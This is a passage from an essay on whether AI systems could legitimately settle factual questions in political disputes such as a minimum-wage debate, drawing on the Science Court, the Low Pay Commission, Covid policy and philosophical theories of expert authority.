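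These results are a good reason not to let a panel of AIs deliberate on behalf of Ana and Ben. They apply less to the Habermas Machine, where people supply the opinions and criticisms. Flechtner says the machine's results have more than one possible explanation, but he doesn't say they are wrong.

### Helping people to disagree

Some disputes have no middle ground for a mediator to find. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss issues such as abortion and war, where people's opinions are part of their identities and each side often distrusts the other's evidence. They doubt that moving people towards the centre is a good measure of success. Someone who shifts from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the AI.

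The prototype CONSIDER is designed to help users understand their own values and where other people differ. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. Another agent turns the summary into a profile of a realistic opponent with its own values and commitments. Fixing the profile in advance is meant to stop the opponent from gradually giving in to the user.

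Another agent then argues from that profile. It raises objections and asks questions, and tries to identify whether the disagreement is about cause and effect or about which values should come first. The first premise of the separation argument requires separating the two in this way. Finally, other models analyse the transcript for points of agreement and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

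Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but no experiment has yet measured whether it changes how users see the facts, their values or the people who disagree with them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that users might treat the conversation as a contest, come away more convinced than before, or start to prefer arguing with a machine to talking with people.

The prototype has another weakness when a dispute turns out to be about facts. It can't search for evidence, and its instructions let it ask about a user's evidence but not dispute it. If Ben greatly overestimated the job losses, CONSIDER might help him see that he and Ana disagreed about the number, but he could still finish the conversation believing his estimate.

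## What experts can and cannot settle in politics

Governments faced the problem behind the separation argument long before chatbots existed. For example, they needed experts to tell them how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, without letting those experts decide whether the increase was worth it. Their attempts to separate these two tasks are the closest thing to a test of AI adjudication.

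### Technocracy and its critics

Technocracy is government by people who hold power because of their expertise rather than through election. No democracy is purely technocratic, but many have technocratic parts. The Bank of England, for example, sets interest rates without asking ministers, though ministers choose the inflation target it has to meet. Defenders point out that most voters can't judge how interest rates affect prices, and that politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. Critics answer that experts who know how to reach a goal have no special insight into which goals are worth having, and that voters can't remove an expert who gets the goals wrong.

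In an essay from the 1960s, Jürgen Habermas described three models of how experts and politicians relate:

- In the decisionist model, which he traced to the sociologist Max Weber, politicians choose the ends and experts find the means.
- In the technocratic model, experts know so much that the facts seem to dictate the decision, and politicians merely sign it.
- In the pragmatist model, which he took from the philosopher John Dewey, experts and politicians question each other in front of the public. Learning what a goal would cost can change the goal, and people's goals influence what experts study.

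The separation argument fits the decisionist model, with an AI as the expert, but Habermas preferred the pragmatist model. A minister who wants to raise the minimum wage to reduce poverty might learn that most poor households have no one earning the minimum wage. She could then look for another way to reduce poverty, or decide that she cares about fair pay for its own sake. Either way, discussing the policy with experts would help her more than a ruling from them.

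### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Politicians often want facts that no expert has. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called a question of fact "trans-scientific" if people can state it in the language of science but science can't answer it.

Weinberg's best-known case concerns the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of genetic mutation. Official bodies at the time considered about 150 millirems a year, roughly a two-hundredth of that dose, acceptable for the public. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. He reported that checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

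The number is so large because the sample size needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size. With a dose 30 times as strong, the experiment would require only about 10 million mice, roughly 900 times fewer. Without the experiment, scientists have to assume how the effect changes at low doses, and their estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the effect rises with the square of the dose, as some indirect evidence suggested, the increase in mutations would be 0.0025% instead of 0.5%.

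Weinberg also included questions about how particular people will behave, which he thought too variable to predict reliably, and questions about which research is most worth doing, which depend on values. A reply, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet.

An AI that understood how radiation damages DNA might predict the effect of a low dose without experiments on mice, so some questions that were trans-scientific in 1972 may become scientific. But it could not observe how employers respond to a minimum wage that no country has tried. Although it could extrapolate from lower ones, Ana and Ben would have to trust its assumptions, as people in 1972 had to trust assumptions about mice.

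Weinberg wanted a different procedure for each kind of question. In a dispute over supersonic airliners, he thought scientists could settle among themselves whether more sunlight causes skin cancer. The effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer was less certain, and he thought formal hearings with opposing experts might clarify it. He left the decision about whether to build the aircraft to politics.

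### The Science Court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to turn such hearings into an institution. He had suggested one in 1967, because he distrusted the committees that usually advised governments on science. As Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, recounts, he thought their members often had preconceived ideas and answered to nobody in public. Journalists called his idea the Science Court. A task force under President Gerald Ford worked out the procedure in 1976:

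1. A case manager for each side submits statements of scientific fact.
2. The judges check that no statement contains a value judgement.
3. Each side accepts or challenges the other's statements.
4. The two sides argue about the challenged statements in public, and cross-examine each other's experts.
5. The judges publish the agreed facts and their opinions on the disputed ones. They may also find that nobody knows enough to say, and suggest research.

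*Science Court Proposal* (Banks, 1980) says a science court's judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no part in the dispute. They would make no policy recommendations. In *Science Court Experiment* (1977), Kantrowitz said the purpose was to give non-scientists the facts they need to decide for themselves. This is very close to the separation argument, except that the court's findings would have informed the parties without binding them.

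The plan for a science court had powerful support for a few months. About 250 people attended a conference on it in September 1976, and by January the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. Critics had also called the plan naive or compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Mazur (1993), a sociologist who had served on the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* that even the name did damage, because it suggested an authority that could decree that the sun goes round the earth.

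The most serious attempt to use a science court came in Minnesota, where the governor proposed one to examine the health effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. The hearing never took place. Among other objections, the farmers questioned whether anyone needed the line and why it should cross their land, and a finding about health would not have settled those questions.

Mazur and Kantrowitz ran some small trials at universities. In one, Mazur asked two scientists who thought power lines were dangerous to list their factual claims, then sent the list to scientists on the other side, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The first pair rewrote the list, and their opponents found the new version much better. The two sides had testified at the same hearings for three years without comparing their positions point by point.

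In these trials, Mazur never had serious trouble separating questions of fact from questions of policy, and he dismissed the philosophical objection as a distraction. In his view, values do no harm in a factual statement if everyone shares them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision. He also found that the experts disagreed about much less than they had thought. This is good evidence for the first premise of the separation argument, although it comes from one of the plan's designers and from seminars in which nobody risked losing land.

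His other findings are less favourable to adjudication. The claims that remained in dispute were always ones that nobody could resolve with existing data, so a judge would have had to answer "we don't know". Mazur concluded that the court didn't need judges, and that a referee could instead help the experts list separately the claims they agreed on and those they disputed. He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. If Parliament were about to raise the minimum wage, Ben would probably be keen to consult the AI and Ana would probably try to delay.

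The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) but dropped its attempt to keep values out. In her version, experts argue for opposing positions on a policy question, and a jury of ordinary citizens gives the verdict. The experts have a reason to expose the assumptions in each other's work, including decisions about how much evidence is enough, and the citizens can then judge those assumptions by their own values. Jurors may misunderstand the science, and twelve or twenty people can't represent every view in a country. But Pamuk's court could have heard all of the Minnesota farmers' objections. Her proposal suggests that an AI could serve as an expert witness or cross-examiner, with people on the jury.

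### Policy choices presented as findings

The Science Court's designers worried about experts who let their politics affect their science. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner raised a different problem in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), arguing that American agencies regularly presented policy choices about chemicals as the results of science. Some officials did this without noticing, but others did it on purpose, because judges tend to defer to agencies on technical matters and because an official who says the science required a limit doesn't have to defend it to the people who will pay for it. The public then can't see that there was a choice to argue about.

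The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1997 decision on ozone fits her description well. The agency tightened its limit on ozone in the air to 0.08 parts per million, after considering a range from 0.07 to 0.09. Ozone has no known level below which it harms nobody, and the agency's own scientific advisers had said that no bright line separated the options and that choosing among them was a policy judgement. The agency's head, Carol Browner, nevertheless defended the new limit as a matter of science, not judgement. The studies could show roughly how many more people would have breathing trouble at 0.09 than at 0.08, but not what number would be acceptable.

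An AI would make it easier to present a political choice as a scientific finding. A minister could ask it "What is the safe limit for ozone?" and announce the number it gave, without either of them saying anything false about the studies. The AI could prevent this by replying that no level is known to be completely safe and giving the expected harm at each possible limit.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for scientists in politics. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in its use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for one policy, and an honest broker sets out the range of policies available and what each would do. Pielke objected most to "stealth" advocates, who argue for a policy while claiming to report only the science.

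Pielke thought the right role for an expert depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so they only need an arbiter to tell them where it is heading. A report like that would not settle an argument about abortion. The minimum wage falls between these cases, since Ana and Ben both want the low-paid to do well but would accept different risks. Pielke would probably give them an honest broker, who lays out the options. He thought committees with varied members did this better than individuals, who tend to leave out options they dislike.

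### Covid-19 and "the science"

During the pandemic, governments closed schools and businesses, and many leaders said they were following the science. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that this phrase concealed value judgements. Before 2020, officials planning for a pandemic had described the evidence for such closures as weak and warned about the social harm they would do. Macedo and Lee argue that health officials then recommended the closures with far more confidence than the evidence allowed, said little about the harm to children and poorer workers, and treated scientists who disagreed as a danger to the public. They also find that American states with stricter rules did not have lower Covid death rates before vaccines arrived.

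Francis Collins, who had directed the US National Institutes of Health, conceded part of this in 2023, when he said that people in public health had attached infinite value to saving a life and none to the disruption of other people's lives. No study of the virus could have supported that weighting, because it is a judgment about what matters.

The rule about staying six feet apart is a simple example. The risk of infection falls gradually with distance, so choosing a distance means trading off infections against whatever people have to give up. Many American schools couldn't fit all their pupils into classrooms at six feet. When the government's health agency reduced the distance in schools to three feet in March 2021, many more pupils could return. Anthony Fauci, the best-known government scientist, told congressional investigators in 2024 that he knew of no studies behind the six-foot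 rule.

Some replies to Macedo and Lee concern whether the closures worked. Comparing states is a weak test, because people stayed at home before anyone ordered them to, and badly hit states had more reason to impose strict rules. A Royal Society review in 2023 concluded that packages of strict measures had reduced transmission in several countries. This is a serious objection to the book's account of the evidence, but it doesn't address the charge about values, because someone could accept that closing schools saved lives and still think the closures weren't worth the harm they caused.

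Another reply is that officials had no time to wait. In March 2020, hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing, and doing nothing until better studies appeared would also have been a choice that could prove wrong. Defenders also point out that governors and prime ministers, not scientists, made the decisions, and that most people at first shared the aim of keeping hospitals from collapsing. In an American poll that April, about two-thirds of respondents worried more that their state would lift restrictions too soon than too late.

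This last reply is the strongest against the charge, because experts conceal very little when they act on a value nearly everyone holds. It is convincing for the first weeks of the pandemic. By the following winter, parents, teachers and shop owners disagreed openly about what to sacrifice for whom, and an official who told them that the science required a school to stay closed was taking a side. This could damage trust in experts even if they were right about the virus. A truthful AI with accurate estimates could have made the same mistake by answering yes or no when people asked whether to close schools.

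### The Low Pay Commission

In Britain, the Low Pay Commission and government ministers share the work of setting the minimum wage, the subject of Ana and Ben's dispute. The Commission is an independent advisory body whose members include worker representatives, employer representatives and independent experts (*LPC summary of evidence 2025*). Ministers give it a remit setting out what they want the minimum wage to achieve. The Commission estimates the effects and recommends rates, and ministers decide whether to accept them. All the Commission's members agreed on its advice for the 2026 rates (*LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates*, 2025).

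In the current remit, *Low Pay Commission Remit 2026* (16 March 2026), the government made two-thirds of median hourly earnings the "key reference point" for the National Living Wage, the main adult rate. It also required the Commission to consider the labour market, the cost of living, the effect on businesses and the wider economy. The government still wanted to abolish the lower rate for people aged 18 to 20, which it called discriminatory, but it let the Commission choose the timing and told it to put young people's job prospects first.

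The UK's Low Pay Commission recommended raising the National Living Wage by 3.9% in April 2027, from £12.71 to £13.21 an hour. Reaching two-thirds of median earnings would have required a 5.7% rise, to £13.44. The Commission also paused the plan to bring young people up to the adult rate. According to EconoTimes' *UK National Living Wage to Rise 3.9% to £13.21, Below LPC Benchmark* (2026), it had found no robust evidence that recent increases had reduced employment, but it was worried about falling vacancies and weak hiring of young people. The government accepted the rates in October, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026).

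The government had also asked what would have to be true before it could aim higher than two-thirds. The Commission answered in *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026) with 352 scenarios for jobs. They combined 11 possible targets, two minimum ages, four assumptions about how far pay rises spread to workers just above the minimum, and four estimates of how employers respond to higher wages. Economists express such estimates as an own-wage elasticity:

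elasticity = percentage change in employment of the affected workers / percentage change in their wages.

At an elasticity of −0.15, a 10% rise in wages reduces the affected workers' employment by 1.5%. The table shows what the four estimates imply if the minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over rises to 70% of median pay by 2029 instead of staying at two-thirds. The Commission tabulated the figures for −0.15, and the other rows scale them in proportion to the elasticity.

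| Elasticity | Source of the estimate | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| +0.47 | British data, 2015–2019 | 157,000 to 210,000 more |
| −0.15 | Median of international studies | 50,000 to 67,000 fewer |
| −0.17 | Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2015–2019 | 57,000 to 76,000 fewer |
| −0.72 | British data, 2019–2025 | 240,000 to 322,000 fewer |

The first and last rows come from the same method applied to different years. The Commission prefers the two middle rows. It thinks the pandemic, which hit low-paying businesses such as restaurants especially hard, explains most of the −0.72. That is a reasonable judgement by people who know the data well, but Ben could still ask why the most recent British figures should count for least.

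The Commission called the choice of target political, and wrote that "what really matters is the Government's risk appetite" for job losses. Until 2015, ministers told the Commission not to damage the job prospects of the low-paid. That year the government set a higher target, although its official forecasters expected this to add about 60,000 people to unemployment by 2020. Anyone could read both instructions and see that ministers had decided to accept more risk, whereas the ozone decision was not made this openly.

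The Commission still has to make some value judgements. When it paused the move towards a single adult rate, it had to weigh equal pay for 19-year-olds against an uncertain threat to their jobs. Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, supported the decision on behalf of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. He wrote that nobody could say for sure whether the minimum wage was to blame for the weak youth job market, and that the risk wasn't worth taking. This judgement involves inductive risk, and a 19-year-old who already has a job might have made it differently.

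The choice of measure matters here too. The Commission cites modelling in which a 20% increase in the minimum wage would reduce absolute child poverty by only 0.4 percentage points, because most poor households have no minimum-wage earner. Relative poverty could rise, because many of the gains go to middle-income families, which raises the median. Workers also report losing paid breaks or having to work harder, and the Commission has no good way to measure how common this is.

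Replacing judgement with a formula can also cause problems. According to Cominetti, a change in the official earnings survey brought more high earners into the 2024 sample. Median pay came out higher than expected, and under the stricter remit then in force this automatically led to an unexpectedly large increase in the minimum wage in 2025. Ministers learned from the results and relaxed the remit, which is closer to Habermas's pragmatist model than to the decisionist one.

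The arrangement hasn't ended the political argument. Employers still complain that targets are arbitrary. The TUC, which represents British unions, said that the 2024 remit constrained the Commission too much, and wanted a target of 75% of median pay. But both complaints are about what ministers asked for, and unions and employers continue to agree on recommendations inside the Commission. The Commission has also been lucky never to have had to report that an increase it recommended destroyed a great many jobs. Its members might find it harder to agree if it had to.

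### How an AI would differ from a body of experts

When a union official and an employer sign the same estimate, their agreement is informative because both have something to lose from it. Ana and Ben each know that somebody on their side had a reason to look for mistakes. An AI has no wages or profits at stake, which removes one source of bias, though its developer may have interests of its own. But this also means that its signature can't reassure either of them in the same way. In *Letter from Peter Kyle to Low Pay Commission* (2026), the business secretary praised this three-part membership and advice based on "both evidence and consensus", of which an AI could supply only the evidence.

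The AI has a clear advantage in scale. It could run the Commission's scenarios for every industry and town, and repeat them whenever new figures appeared. It could also collect each side's claims, ask for clearer wording and list what they agree on in thousands of disputes, as Mazur did by hand in one. But it couldn't supply missing data. The Commission has asked the tax authority to collect data on the hours people work, which would help more with its hardest questions than any further analysis. A mistake in a widely used AI could also affect many decisions in many countries at once, whereas a mistake by the Commission affects one set of rates until the following year.

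If the developer keeps a fixed version of an AI available, people can have it repeat an analysis with no memory of its earlier conclusion, which a committee cannot do. They could give it the same data a hundred times, tell it that a union had asked in half the runs and an employer in the other half, and see whether the estimate changed. This would be a valuable check, given how much a stated perspective affected the results of the AI analysts described earlier. Consistency is less useful when the rule is faulty, as the 2025 increase showed.

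People are easier to hold accountable than an AI. MPs can question the Commission's chair, ministers can replace its members, and voters can remove the ministers who accepted its advice. A developer can withdraw or retrain an AI, but the AI loses nothing if people lose their jobs because of its estimate. A named person would therefore have to adopt the AI's findings and answer for them. Even that wouldn't show that anyone had a right to impose the findings on Ana and Ben.

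The most helpful difference is that anyone can question an AI for as long as they like. Few citizens will ever speak to a commissioner, and a printed report doesn't cover objections its writers didn't foresee. Ben could ask the AI to redo the job estimates with an elasticity of −0.72, and Ana could ask what happens if the pandemic years are left out. Such requests are better than asking the AI to explain itself, because another economist can check a recalculation, while a fluent explanation may not describe how the AI reached its answer. Unions and employers could make such requests before they meet, then spend the meeting on the assumptions that changed the result.

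## When an AI's ruling would be legitimate

Suppose an AI is always right about the minimum wage, and Ana and Ben both know this. The AI tells them that a proposed increase would eliminate 1% of low-paid jobs. Ben can't sensibly go on believing that the figure is 10%, but the fourth premise of the separation argument is the stronger claim that it is legitimate to bind him to a correct and credible finding.

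A finding of fact can bind people when a decision depends on it. If a law raised the minimum wage automatically unless the AI predicted job losses of more than 2%, and the AI predicted 1%, Ben would have to pay his staff more. An authority is legitimate if it has a right to make such decisions, which usually gives other people a duty to comply. Ben could agree that the AI's prediction was right and still ask why it should determine what he has to pay.

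### Why being right may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people have authority over others because they know more. He wrote in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation would help you most, but that doesn't entitle her to perform it without your permission.

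Estlund accepts that something could connect expertise to authority, but he sets a condition for it:

1. Nobody has authority over other people without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.
2. A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken.
3. Some qualified points of view would reject the claim that a particular person or group knows best.
4. So knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone authority.

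Estlund doesn't define "qualified" exactly. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, he excludes people who object to an arrangement because it doesn't make them king or gives too much power to the fairies. But he includes people who deny that the pope is a moral expert, even if the pope is one. His hardest case is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps a population govern itself well, but replies that the educated minority might also have biases, such as racism, that cancel the benefit, and that a reasonable person could suspect this without being able to prove it.

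Ben could have a similar suspicion about an AI, for instance that its training left a bias no test has found. Even if he were wrong, his suspicion would be reasonable. But if the AI had correctly predicted the effects of several hundred wage increases, his doubts would begin to look as unreasonable as the objection about fairies. Estlund's argument is therefore weaker against an AI that only estimates job losses than against one that claims to know what is fair, because people can't check an AI's record on fairness until they agree on the right answers.

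The economist Bryan Caplan replied in the same Cato Unbound debate that "because I know best" is a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's condition came close to assuming that democracy was right. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that the condition would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy, since reasonable people object to all of them. Estlund can answer that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that a fellow citizen is wiser. That explains why Ana and Ben should have one vote each, but not why a majority should be free to act on a figure everyone knows is false.

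### The case for rule by the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan begins his defence of epistocracy, or rule by people who know best, with a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man because they disliked his face, the state would have no right to punish him. Brennan thinks the same applies to elections:

1. It is unjust to force people to live with important decisions that somebody made incompetently.
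2. Voters and legislators sometimes decide incompetently, for example by ignoring well-established facts.
3. So they have no right to impose those decisions.
4. If another procedure would decide more competently, using it is less unjust.

Caplan's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents Brennan's argument as a clever answer to Estlund. Brennan claims that incompetence is a reason to take power away, not that expertise entitles anyone to power, so voters also have to justify their authority.

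The weak point is the fourth step. When a court throws out an incompetent jury's verdict, it usually orders a new trial with another jury rather than asking the best-informed spectator to decide. Suppose a legislature rejected the wage increase because its members believed the 10% figure, although the AI had told them 1%. Under Brennan's argument, Ana has a legitimate complaint, but the legislature could answer it by voting again with the right figure. The argument therefore supports a duty to take correct findings into account more clearly than it supports the AI's right to decide.

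Joseph Raz's theory gives an AI a better chance. Raz thought that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs, as Peter explains in *Political Authority and Expertise*. His argument can be set out like this:

1. People have reasons for acting that don't depend on what any authority tells them.
2. On some matters, a person would act better on those reasons by following an authority than by deciding alone.
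3. On those matters, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
4. So the authority's directives bind that person on those matters.

A shopkeeper already has a reason not to make her customers sick. She will probably make fewer of them sick if she follows the food agency's rule about how cold to keep chicken than if she guesses. She has a duty to follow the rule even if she doesn't understand the microbiology and didn't vote for the agency.

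An AI that was always right about job losses would easily pass this test on that question, because legislators who want to help the low-paid would do better using its estimate than their own. But the estimate doesn't settle whether losing 1% of jobs is acceptable. On Peter's reading, Raz requires an authority to have expertise about people's reasons for acting, or to defer to someone who has it, and an AI that knew only the facts would lack some of that expertise.

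People also need a way to tell that the AI is helping them act better. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that under Raz's account, people can rely on an authority's record even if they can't follow its reasoning. But they still have to be able to judge the record, which they might not be if the AI were far more intelligent than they were. This would be a smaller problem for predictions that people can check against later events, such as a forecast of next month's unemployment figures.

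In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff rejects rule by experts without denying that experts exist or relying on a condition like Estlund's. He thinks an expert's authority has to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey, which it can't do if their policy of obeying has much the same problems as their own judgement. If Ben is too partisan to judge a study of the minimum wage, for example, he may also be too partisan to choose which AI to obey. This difficulty disappears if everyone knows the AI is right, but we couldn't assume that about any actual system.

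### Consent, public reasons and equal standing

Consent could give an AI authority even if it sometimes made mistakes. If Ana and Ben both promised to accept its ruling, the loser would have a duty to keep that promise. But a minimum wage law applies to millions of people who made no such promise. A majority could vote to let the AI decide, but if Ben voted against the plan, he wouldn't have consented to it. People also need to know what they are consenting to, so a vague agreement to let AI "help the government" wouldn't cover a ruling on wages.

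Another possible ground for legitimacy is public justification, which requires rulers to give reasons that citizens can examine and accept as reasons, even if they disagree with the conclusion. John Rawls, its best-known defender, allowed citizens to rely on uncontroversial science. An AI might meet the requirement by publishing its data and calculations, but the most accurate method may be one that no human can follow. Rost considers this one of two problems with rule by a superintelligence that better institutions couldn't fix. The other is that citizens would have no effective way to contest its power, even if it never misused it.

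Someone could object that this demands too much, since most people accept weather forecasts without understanding the equations. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes human rule illegitimate because officials who hide their reasons violate duties to the public, and algorithms may have no such duties. If so, an opaque AI isn't illegitimate for the same reason a secretive minister would be. But the people who put the AI in charge still have duties, and Ben could reasonably ask them why they relied on a method that nobody could check.

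A third possible ground is citizens' equal standing. On this view, democracy is valuable partly because no citizen has to defer to another as a superior, so an equal vote matters even when the majority chooses badly. This counts against giving economists extra votes, but Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, doubts that it counts against rule by an AI, because a machine has no social rank and everyone would be equally subject to its decisions. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, also thinks the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, don't apply to AI rule.

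Lechterman discusses the idea that people would feel alienated from laws made by an AI, even good ones, because they had no part in making them. He isn't sure how much this should count against a large reduction in injustice. Donahue argues that a people needs the chance to achieve something moral together. If a country abolished child labour because an AI ordered it to, its citizens couldn't take the credit they would deserve for persuading one another to do it. Both points apply more to laws than to estimates. Few people would feel alienated because a machine had counted the jobs. Even if the people who obey an AI are equal to one another, they may not be equal to the company that controls it.

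### Whether truths about value fit together

An AI might seem entitled to settle the whole dispute if it knew what was fair as well as how many jobs would disappear. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it could work out the answers. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that truths form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If so, a model could use the truths it already has to fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data.

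Suppose a three-by-three grid contains a single cross. If you know that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. Similarly, if you know that New York is east of San Francisco, you can infer that San Francisco is west of New York.

Truths about value may not fit together the way factual truths do. Value pluralists, including Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, held that there are several distinct values, that they can conflict, and that no common unit measures them all. If two of your beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be wrong. But you might believe that you have a duty to tell a friend his novel is bad and a duty to spare his feelings. On the pluralist view, both beliefs can be true, and you will have something to regret whichever duty you neglect.

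If pluralists are right, an AI can't rely as heavily on consistency to correct or complete its knowledge of values. Filtering contradictions out of its training data could even do harm by removing real moral conflicts. Queloz describes a model called Kaleido, trained on 218,000 values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations, that lists considerations on both sides of a choice. He thinks this could remind people of things they had overlooked. But Kaleido's relevance scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration in a given situation, not how much it should matter.

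Utilitarians reject the starting point because they think only well-being has value in itself. If they are right, an AI could in principle weigh higher pay against lost jobs on a single scale. Pluralists can accept that some choices are better than others without such a scale, so an AI might learn to judge new cases by comparing them with old ones, much as people do. Queloz accepts that a better model could predict which considerations people would find relevant, but he maintains that the person who has to act must still judge what is most important, and that nobody else can do this for them.

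That last claim is more convincing for personal decisions than for legislation. Members of parliament already decide what matters most on behalf of people who would have decided differently. Queloz's argument still shows a problem with assuming that an AI is always right about values. Some questions may have no single correct answer, and then the AI's authority can't come from its accuracy.

### Four powers an AI could have

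An AI could have several kinds of power over a dispute, and an argument for giving it one may not justify giving it the others. The table lists four, from least to most demanding.

| Power | Minimum wage example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Estimates job losses for anyone who asks | No mandate, because people may ignore it, but it should state its assumptions |
| Finding facts under a mandate | Reports whether losses would exceed a limit of 2% set by law | Consent of the parties or a law; a published measure, method and evidence threshold; a record others can check; appeal; a way to replace the AI |
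| Applying a standard set by a legislature | Decides whether a firm's pay counts as "unfair" under a statute | All of the above, plus reasons in each case and an appeal to people who can reconsider what the word means |
| Setting the standard | Decides how many lost jobs are acceptable | A right to choose between values, which accuracy doesn't provide |

An AI that only answers questions can still affect people who never chose to use it, for example if every bank relied on its forecasts. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish illegitimate authority from illegitimate coercion. They think coercion is the more promising basis for requiring democratic control of how developers shape AI, though supporters of this argument would have to show that an AI's design can coerce its users. A user who can easily switch to another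 AI is probably not coerced.

A mandate specifies which question the AI should answer and lets everyone else know what will follow from the answer. It should include the value premises from earlier sections, such as how to define poverty and how much evidence is enough. If the legislature leaves these out, the AI will have to choose them and so will set part of the standard without permission.

Appeals are necessary even for an AI assumed to be always right, because someone may have given it the wrong payroll records. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends a credible appeals process, with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. A worker who lost a case could then appeal to someone other than the software company. The paper also recommends making the rules for AI in institutions whose authority people already recognise, and explaining decisions in locally familiar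 ways.

Governments will need such procedures soon. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that each agency keep a dossier on every AI system it uses, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update to a system amounted to amending a rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing rules. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, rather than because of its expertise. An audit could show that the AI applied a standard accurately, but not that the standard was fair.

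The power to remove an AI also has risks. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks the decision makes it clearer who is responsible but weakens expert government. Similarly, a minister who disliked an AI's estimate of job losses could replace the AI with one that gave a lower estimate. The law should therefore specify who may replace the AI and on what grounds, and require that person to publish how the old and new versions answered the same questions.

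### A building dispute

Suppose a builder and a homeowner disagree about an extension. One wall leans slightly, and the homeowner is holding back the last £8,000 of the bill. They agree in writing to let an AI arbitrator decide, and each sends it photographs, measurements and the contract. The AI finds that the wall leans by 30 millimetres and rules that this falls short of the "good workmanship" the contract requires. It reduces the bill by £3,000.

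This ruling is easy to justify even though "good workmanship" is partly evaluative. Both sides chose the arbitrator and knew which questions it would decide, and the ruling affects hardly anyone else. The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes in November 2025. A human arbitrator reviews its draft rulings.

The ruling would usually bind the parties even if the AI had made a mistake. Under US federal law, a court can set aside an arbitrator's award for fraud, bias or exceeding the powers the parties gave, but generally not for getting the facts wrong. People accept this because they want a quick and final decision. The AI could therefore have authority over this dispute without being right. Estlund made the related argument that being right isn't enough to give someone authority in politics.

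The homeowner and builder's agreement to use the AI would be less convincing if the builder had named it in a standard contract that no local firm would change. A builder with hundreds of disputes also has a reason to choose an AI that tends to favour builders, whereas a homeowner may use one only once. And the two of them can't consent for a neighbour whose house the wall might fall on.

### When agreed facts amount to persecution

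Courts often have to decide whether undisputed facts meet a partly evaluative standard. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the US Supreme Court had to decide how closely judges should examine an immigration agency's answer to such a question.

Douglas Urias-Orellana and his family fled El Salvador and applied for asylum. He testified that a hitman had been after him since 2016, had shot two of his half-brothers and had vowed to kill the whole family. Men threatened him after each of several moves within the country, and one assaulted him when he visited his home town. The immigration judge believed him but decided that he hadn't suffered "persecution". The judge applied a precedent under which death threats qualified only if they were so menacing that they caused significant actual suffering or harm, and Urias-Orellana had submitted no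 medical or psychological evidence of such suffering or harm.

Appeals courts disagreed about how to review such a decision. By the Supreme Court's count, five deferred to the agency on the whole question, while six deferred on what had happened but, at least officially, decided for themselves whether it met the legal standard. On 4 March 2026 the Court ruled unanimously that courts must defer on both, accepting the agency's conclusion unless any reasonable adjudicator would have been compelled to reach the opposite one.

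The Court didn't decide whether Urias-Orellana had been persecuted. It also didn't decide whether the agency was using the right definition, because he hadn't challenged it. The government's lawyers accepted that courts should review purely legal questions about the standard without deferring to the agency. The case therefore separates three of the tasks an AI might take on: finding out what happened, deciding whether it counts as persecution, and deciding what persecution means.

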